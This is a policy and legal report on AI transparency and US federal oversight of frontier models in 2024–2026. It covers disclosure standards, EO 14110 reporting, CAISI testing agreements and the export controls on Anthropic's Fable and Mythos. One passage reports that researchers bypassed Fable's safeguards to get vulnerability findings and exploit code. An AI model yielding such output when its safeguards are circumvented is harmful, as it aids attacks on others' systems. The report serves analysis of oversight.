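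### What a developer can reasonably keep secret

Requiring developers to publish everything would be a bad rule, because the working attacks that help developers most would also help criminals. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse gives examples of what to publish and what may need to be limited to a smaller audience.

| May be useful to publish | May need a limited audience |
|---|---|
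| The general method for building threat scenarios | Detailed threat scenarios |
| Broad categories of attacker | Information about specific pathogens |
| The factors used to rank scenarios | Risk estimates for particular scenarios |
| The general approach to quantifying risk | New routes to harm found during the assessment |
| How the company chose and organised its experts | Steps in making, weaponising or delivering an agent |

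Under this division, developers mostly publish their methods and share the results with a smaller group. The public might learn that a company multiplies likelihood by severity, but not that it estimated the chance of a particular attack at one in a thousand. NIST also warns that several details that look harmless may be dangerous together, which makes it hard to clear a report for publication one sentence at a time. Export controls and the federal policy on dangerous biological research can also restrict what a developer may publish.

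The advice on cyber misuse favors more openness. NIST suggests that companies share their full process for estimating risk and their estimates where possible, so that outside security experts can challenge the assumptions. If the whole analysis is too sensitive, a company can still publish its methods, data sources and the questions it couldn't answer. The difference between the two appendices seems sensible. Thousands of professionals defend computer networks and can act on what they read, whereas a newly published method for making a pathogen may help attackers long before anyone has a countermeasure.

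None of this does much to justify leaving out the red-team details. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that six people worked for four weeks, that two were security specialists and that they had the design documents. The testers' names might need protection, and so would the prompts that worked. But the team's size, skills, hours and level of access are among the safest facts to disclose, so security is probably not the reason when a card omits them. Readers need these facts to interpret a failure to break in.

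A company can show the full version to a trusted evaluator and publish a shorter one that leaves out the details that really are dangerous. NIST mentions both government and private evaluators as possible recipients of the full version. The public benefits only if the evaluator can publish its own judgement, as SecureBio did, and the draft doesn't tell developers to allow this. A company can also mark what it has removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has redactions and a section on their scope, so readers at least know that something is missing.

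Public disclosure attracts scrutiny when it is detailed enough. Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) published *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long commentary on their system card. In one heading, Mowshowitz accuses the company of "gaslighting" readers about one of its threat models. The accusation, fair or not, was possible only because the system card was public.

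### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's reporting framework covers an organisation, whereas a system card covers a model. Every participating organisation answers the same questions. The framework grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, to find a way of monitoring whether organisations followed the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the result is a set of structured questions built around those actions, on topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

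The OECD launched the framework in February 2025. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations, and the first round eventually produced 25. Participants must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and report at least once every 12 months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

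The OECD publishes the answers under the name of the organisation that submitted them, and its disclaimer says that it doesn't review, verify or redact them first. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* adds that being listed on the OECD's site is not an endorsement or a certification. Journalists, researchers and rivals are left to spot false answers, which could embarrass a company because they would contradict a signed statement.

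Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, and it takes account of AI agents. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had already promised to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on that list, which covers only promises to use the new version.

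This breadth suits the framework's purpose of spreading common habits, but may be less useful to anyone worried about frontier models. Practice 7.1 calls for the results of tests on a particular model, whereas a Hiroshima report can describe a company's general approach to testing without giving any results. Hiroshima reports do let readers compare companies' answers to the same question, across borders and from one year to the next. NIST suggests that developers align their transparency reports with the G7 code.

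### STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has a narrower focus, the details that companies often leave out when they publish results from tests of dangerous capabilities. STREAM, short for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of the details readers need to interpret those results. Its first version covers chemical and biological evaluations. Three lead authors, working independently, each built on an earlier checklist by one of the team. Outside reviewers with experience in transparency standards, in the design of such evaluations or in research on chemical and biological misuse then commented on the draft.

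Under STREAM, a grader gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest. If there were 20 criteria, a report that satisfied ten and partly satisfied six would earn 13 points. NIST's documentation lists have no such scale, so if a company says it described its method in enough detail to reproduce and a critic disagrees, there is no agreed way to settle the matter. With STREAM, they can argue about whether the report meets a specific criterion.

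A simple total of a report's STREAM scores treats every criterion as equally important, so a report could lose only one point for omitting the fact that mattered most. A company can also score highly by clearly describing poor tests. STREAM covers evaluations of what a model can do, so a report could get a perfect score without addressing whether the model's safeguards work.

A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The companies wrote those reports before STREAM existed, so any shortfall was not a failure to comply. The aim was to find small changes that would help readers and to learn which recommendations companies might find hard to follow.

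### How complete disclosure is in practice

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, to track whether the industry is becoming more or less open. Its indicators go well beyond safety, ranging from the data and labour used to build a model to its capabilities and its effects on users.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team designed a new set of indicators, had outside reviewers check them and then contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared reports on themselves, and the team prepared six more. It scored all 13, let the companies respond and finalised the scores in December 2025.

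The 13 companies scored 40.69 on average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Without IBM, the average was about 36.

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes in the measurement. The indicators changed, as the first edition had said they would, and so did the set of companies assessed. Participation probably mattered too. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators as part of the exercise, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44, not far above the 2025 figure. In 2025, nearly half the companies wrote no report, so they had less opportunity to disclose anything new. If so, much of the openness in 2024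 depended on companies being asked for information and agreeing to provide it.

Even in 2024, 11 of the 14 developers scored below 65. They did best on user interfaces, capabilities and basic facts about the model, and worse on what went into building it. Only one of the 20 highest-scoring indicators concerned those inputs. Practice 7.1 is most permissive about training data, which is one of those inputs, so the guidance gives companies the least encouragement to disclose information in an area where they already share little.

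A company earns points on the index for disclosing something, whether or not it reflects well on the company, so a developer could score highly by describing a weak red team. The index also covers training data and labour, so IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its models are the safest or that its testing is the best. IBM's models also aren't among the most capable, and dangerous capabilities are more likely to appear first in the models of companies that may have disclosed much less.

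## Where an agency's power to bind comes from

US federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them by statute, known as delegated authority, so NIST could not make its advice on red-teaming and disclosure binding by replacing "should" with "shall". Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies operate, an agency may issue a binding rule or impose a sanction only "within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law".

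### From a statute to a penalty

Suppose Congress wanted every frontier model developer to send its red-team results to the government within 30 days of finishing the tests. It would probably pass a short statute and let an agency settle details such as which models are covered and what a report must contain. The duty to report would then depend on several steps.

| Step | What happens | If the step is missing |
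|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Congress passes a statute that lets an agency make rules on the subject | A court can strike the rule down, however sensible it is |
| Proposal | The agency publishes a draft and its legal basis in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal | Companies cannot object in time, and a court can set the rule aside |
| Comment | Anyone may send objections, and the agency must respond to the significant ones | A court can set the rule aside |
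| Final rule | The agency publishes the final text with its reasons, usually at least 30 days before it takes effect | The proposal binds nobody |
| Investigation | The agency uses statutory powers to demand records or testimony | A breach may stay hidden unless the company admits it or an employee reports it |
| Penalty | The agency or a court imposes a fine, or a court orders the company to comply | Breaking the rule has no legal cost |
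| Court review | A company asks a judge whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons | The agency could exceed its powers unchecked |

The power to make a rule doesn't include the power to punish people who break it, so Congress has to provide for investigations and penalties as well.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a regulation has the "force and effect of law" only if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on a grant of power from Congress, and follows the procedures that Congress requires. Chrysler had filed reports with the government on its employment of women and minorities, and it sued to stop officials from releasing them. The officials relied on disclosure regulations that the Labor Department had issued under an executive order. Those regulations did not meet the last two conditions, because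 the Court found no statute in which Congress had plausibly authorised them and the department had not taken public comments. An executive order could not make up for either defect.

### Why agencies can issue guidance without public comment

Rulemaking is slow, and Congress did not want agencies to go through it each time they explained themselves. The APA therefore exempts two kinds of statement from its rulemaking procedures: "interpretative rules", in which an agency explains what it thinks existing law means, and "general statements of policy", in which it describes how it plans to use its discretion. An agency can publish either quickly. Without the exemption, agencies might well publish less advice, and companies would have to guess what officials thought.

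In return, the agency gives up legal force. The Labor Department advised in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers had no right to overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010 without taking comments. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), because an agency can revise an interpretation by the same procedure it used to issue it. But the Court also stressed that such interpretations lack the force of law. If an employer refuses to pay overtime, the department has to show that the employer broke the statute or a proper regulation, not just that it ignored the department's advice.

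The same freedom makes guidance easy to discard. NIST could withdraw its draft on misuse risk by posting a notice on its website. It took public comments on both versions of the draft, but comments alone don't make the draft binding, because Congress hasn't delegated NIST the power to issue binding rules on the subject.

Agencies can be tempted to call a document guidance and then treat it as a rule. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged a 1998 document in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told state officials to check whether plants' permits required enough emissions monitoring and to demand more where they did not. The document ended with a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears many challenges to agency action, set the whole document aside despite the disclaimer.

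The court's test looks at how the agency behaves. Guidance is binding in practice if the agency does any of the following:

- treats the document as controlling, in the way it would treat a formal rule
- bases enforcement on it
- leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply.

An agency that does these things has to go through the rulemaking it skipped.

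NIST's draft passes this test easily, because NIST issues no permits and brings no enforcement cases. But if Congress created a licensing office for frontier models, and its staff rejected every application that departed from NIST's 20 practices, a developer could argue that the office had turned advice into an unlawful rule. The office could fix this by proposing those practices as a regulation, if its statute allowed it.

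### Old statutes and new technology

Congress has passed few statutes about AI. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, counts more than 120 AI bills introduced, of which only a handful became law, mostly as parts of larger packages that promote research. An agency that wants to regulate foundation models must therefore usually find its authority in a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder.

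The EPA relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that assumed a national shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power of such economic and political significance, and that a vague phrase in an old statute was not enough. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine.

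In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It overruled *Chevron*, a precedent under which judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The case concerned a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers the government placed on board. The statute allowed for observers but did not clearly settle whether these boats had to pay them. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it do what is "appropriate", and judges must respect that discretion within its limits.

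An agency might read its decades-old power to make safety rules for "dangerous articles" as covering AI models. Before 2024, its lawyers could have argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their reading reasonable. A judge would now ask whether that was the best reading, and might also want clearer words in the statute before letting the agency govern a whole industry. Supporters of the two decisions say that elected legislators should make choices this large. But when Congress doesn't act, an agency may be unable to respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the statute passed.

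### What Congress authorised NIST to do

NIST has a recent statute that is expressly about AI, so it doesn't need to stretch an old one. Congress passed it in January 2021, and it appears in the U.S. Code at title 15, section 278h-1. (NIST misprints the title as 14, which covers the Coast Guard, in a footnote to its draft.) The operative verbs are mild. NIST "shall":

- "advance collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines, and associated methods"
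- "support the development of a risk-mitigation framework for deploying artificial intelligence systems"
- "support the development of technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy" AI.

The word "shall" here binds only NIST. Congress ordered the agency to write and support guidelines but did not require any company to follow them.

The same section of the U.S. Code lets NIST's director support "best practices and voluntary standards" in many areas, among them the ability of AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, auditing mechanisms, and "model documentation", including testing processes and results. These areas cover much of what red-teamers do and what system cards contain. Congress had these subjects in mind in 2021 and chose voluntary standards for them, so it is very hard to argue that it also meant to let NIST issue binding rules.

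Congress also told NIST to produce "a voluntary risk management framework", and barred it from using that framework to require particular technology products or services. The section gives NIST no power to make binding rules, demand records, inspect a developer or impose a fine. It does let NIST sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. CAISI tests models under agreements of this kind, with the developers' consent.

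*West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* therefore make little difference to NIST, because it has no ambiguous grant of power that those decisions could take away. If NIST retitled its draft "Binding Rules for Foundation Models" and changed every "should" to "shall", the draft would fail at the first step in the table.

Only Congress can fill that gap, and so far its members have proposed narrower measures. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when they use AI, but it would place no new requirements on private developers.

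### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

The federal government has tried once to make developers report their red-team results. NIST could not compel them to report, so President Biden used a different part of the Commerce Department and a much older statute.

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. The President can tell a cabinet secretary what to work on, but companies are not part of the executive branch, so the President can impose a duty on them only with a power that comes from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court found no statute or constitutional power that allowed the seizure, and the mills went back to their owners.

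Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce two relevant instructions. Section 4.1, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary 270 days to establish guidelines, through NIST, that would "enable" developers to conduct red-team tests. Under section 4.2, the Secretary "shall require" companies developing potential dual-use models to give the government certain information on an ongoing basis. They would have to report:

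- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve the results.

The order tied the last item to tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST had written that guidance, companies were to report any red-team tests they had conducted on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. NIST's guidance would still have been voluntary, but it would have affected what companies had to report.

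Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they chose to run, but it did not require them to run any. A developer that ran no tests could therefore have truthfully reported that it had no results, and so avoided disclosing problems that testing might have found.

### How the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act

The order drew its power to compel companies from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for securing industrial supplies for national defence. Section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the President to obtain information and reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

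Section 705 also provides the enforcement steps that NIST lacks. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $10,000 about every 30 seconds, so the prison term and the court orders are the more serious threats. General federal sentencing law does, however, allow larger fines for organisations.

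President Obama had delegated this power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and the department had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for export controls. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 2023 order's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers.

To make the reports regular, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and gave the public 30 days to comment. The duty would have applied to any American company or person that planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. It would also have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, if its machines had fast enough connections. The two thresholds fit together, since a cluster at the second one would reach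 the first in

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days

at its theoretical top speed. Real clusters run well below that, and at 40% of top speed the run would take about 29 days. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a much lower threshold in the executive order, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and BIS planned a separate survey for them.

Under the proposed rule, a company that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the next six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions, including some on red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. If it then had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for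 seven quarters in a row.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It noted that the computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. The text of the proposed rule covered the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" but did not mention NIST. That would have weakened the order's link between the report and NIST's guidance, and left BIS to decide through its questions which testing was relevant.

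The public would not have seen this information, because section 705 keeps whatever a company supplies in confidence secret unless the President finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. The rule would have helped officials compare developers, but it would not have helped a hospital choose between two models. NIST's voluntary advice on transparency reports is meant to help with such choices.

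### Whether the statute reached that far

Two trade groups objected mainly to the workload. SIIA (2024) accepted that BIS had a role under the order and the Defense Production Act, but criticised the quarterly schedule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports instead. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of a Korean War-era law.

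Mehra's policy brief, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives the fullest legal case against the duty. Section 705 lets the President collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, so Mehra argues that the information must serve the Act's purpose of keeping goods and services critical to defence available. Presidents have used the Act for minerals, ventilators and vaccines, which were scarce or at risk of becoming so, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra thought reports on what models might do wrong looked like groundwork for regulating them. Mehra also says that a court might apply *West Virginia* and require clearer statutory language from Congress.

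BIS had anticipated some of this in the Federal Register. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could disable them or use similar models to develop weapons. On this view, a red-team result is information about the quality of a defence supply, like a test report on steel.

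The statute's wording supports BIS fairly well on scarcity. The sentence Congress added in 2003 covers studies of industry's "capabilities", and a study can be useful before any shortage exists. Mehra also relies heavily on the executive order's general statements about fraud, bias and lost jobs, but section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Under the brief's reading, a President could use the Act to make developers train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which seems much more intrusive than asking them for a report.

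The major questions argument also looks weak on BIS's figures. Even at a generous $500 an hour, 5,000 hours of work comes to $2.5 million a year across the whole industry, far below the scale of restructuring the country's electricity supply. Mehra expects larger costs from specialised staff and delayed products but gives no dollar figure. *Loper Bright* could have helped either side. A judge would have decided independently what counts as an industry study, but Congress uses words like "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to leave a choice to the President.

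A better objection might have been that BIS wanted quarterly reports for as long as a company kept training large models. A study normally ends, and reporting with no end date begins to resemble supervision. LawAI, a legal research institute, judged from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely. It expected the reporting duty to last unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

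### What remained after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. According to CIO Dive, the White House considered the reporting requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, and none seems to have appeared since, so the quarterly reporting requirement never became binding.

If BIS had finalized the rule before the order was revoked, the revocation would not have automatically repealed it. The department would probably have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons, although officials could have stopped sending out questions in the meantime. A duty that rests on an executive order alone can end as soon as the order is revoked.

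The revocation removed the President's instruction to use section 705 but left the section in place. A later President could order another survey of AI developers without new authority from Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act remained in force.

That condition has not been secure, because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* recorded, and Congress later revived them for a year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then proposed extending them to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a longer renewal, to September 2031, but the Congressional Research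 Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching Senate bill as of August.

If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether the power to demand reports survived. Section 705's wording continues the power for two years after the Act ends, but a note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's expiry clause for the section's termination. A developer that received a survey during a lapse could at least argue that it did not have to answer.

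President Trump has not revived the reporting duty. The June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, does not require licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Federal officials therefore still need a developer's consent to test a model before its release.

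## Government testing by agreement in the United States

CAISI regularly tests American models before their release. No law entitles it to see them, so it relies on agreements with developers. According to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*, the centre signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and joined its British counterpart in testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three more agreements followed on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

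NIST has since renamed the centre again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The centre was still called CAISI in the summer of 2026, when the government restricted the release of two companies' models.

### What a developer hands over, and what happens to the findings

Under these agreements, developers let CAISI evaluate models before public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can measure what the model itself can do. The agreements also cover testing after release, joint research, and work in classified settings, where evaluators could use attack methods that the government would not show to a company.

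Experts from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not yet released. The total may include several evaluations of the same model.

The findings go to the developer, which may use them to improve the model, and to officials who want to know what American and foreign models can do. Suppose CAISI found, a week before a launch, that a model could break into a hospital's network without human help. CAISI could warn the company and brief other agencies. The company could then fix the problem, postpone the launch or go ahead on schedule. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, observes that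 nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, which would be nearly $90 million.

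Like CAISI, AISI has no regulatory powers, but it seems to have more influence. Its work informs British regulation, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

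The cards may understate what CAISI does. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government among those who red-teamed Fable's safeguards before launch, and a classified finding would not appear in a public card. Still, readers have evidence that AISI's tests found real flaws and no comparable evidence about CAISI's.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

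President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) called the June order a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

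The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and sets a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
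3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process, even though NIST treats both dangers as reasons for testing in its draft. The tests are also classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Under the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a company could work out whether it was covered from the amount of computing it planned to use.

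The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 October and release it to the public a month later, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Thirty days is the maximum, and the company could hand the model over on 28 September, or not at all, without breaking any rule.

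Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't treat the order as a source of licensing power, but section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to federal departments. Ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used such a power to require a licence for two models.

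The order doesn't name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work on testing, and they need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

### A framework without a public text

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of the framework's contents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests would assess models' offensive cyber capabilities and that officials had met the order's deadline.

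Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the measures that testers would use or a starting date. In September, a coalition was still asking the President to publish the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but that doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. Unless the procedure is published, outsiders can't tell how long a company that claims to have followed the framework gave the government to test its model.

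### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those it employed. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

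| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 25 June | News emerges that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets named organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
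| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI's planned date for the full release of GPT-5.6 |

The controls followed a red-team finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce the code.

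This is an argument about marginal risk, like the one in NIST's draft. It is a good reply to the Amazon report, but it is less informative about what a more determined attacker might get from Fable by a similar method. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. The government's side is harder to assess because the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release had led to the controls and damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

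### The legal basis, and why lawyers dispute it

The power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations under it. BIS can send an "is informed" letter to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Unlike the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, the letter to Anthropic took effect immediately.

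Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities Commerce cited in it. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter nevertheless covered foreign nationals of every country, and Commerce didn't explain in it what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The other is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

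Even if the models are controlled technology, Commerce also has to show that letting someone use them is an export. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of a model's weights would probably qualify, but a Fable user receives only answers to prompts, not the weights or code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes a similar point about users abroad, who gain access to a capability while the technology stays on American servers.

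Commerce's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model's ability, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from obtaining it.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this would stretch the existing regulations considerably. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulations also exclude "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it. Distillation is also laborious, so it would be odd to treat it more strictly.

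Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the case was stronger, with plausible legal authority but unclear facts. Rozenshtein also suggested that some individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter targeted the models as a whole and named no such item. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

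### How Commerce lifted the controls

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a licence. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

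Lutnick lifted the remaining controls four days later. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, which lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic's promises were therefore backed by a threat, unlike ordinary pledges. Commerce had obtained from one company the kind of reporting commitment it had failed to impose on the whole industry. But the public learned the terms from a news agency's account of a letter, and they don't apply to Anthropic's competitors.

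Anthropic had objected on 12 June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale, but under such a process other developers would also have known what standard they had to meet.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

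Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before any wider release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

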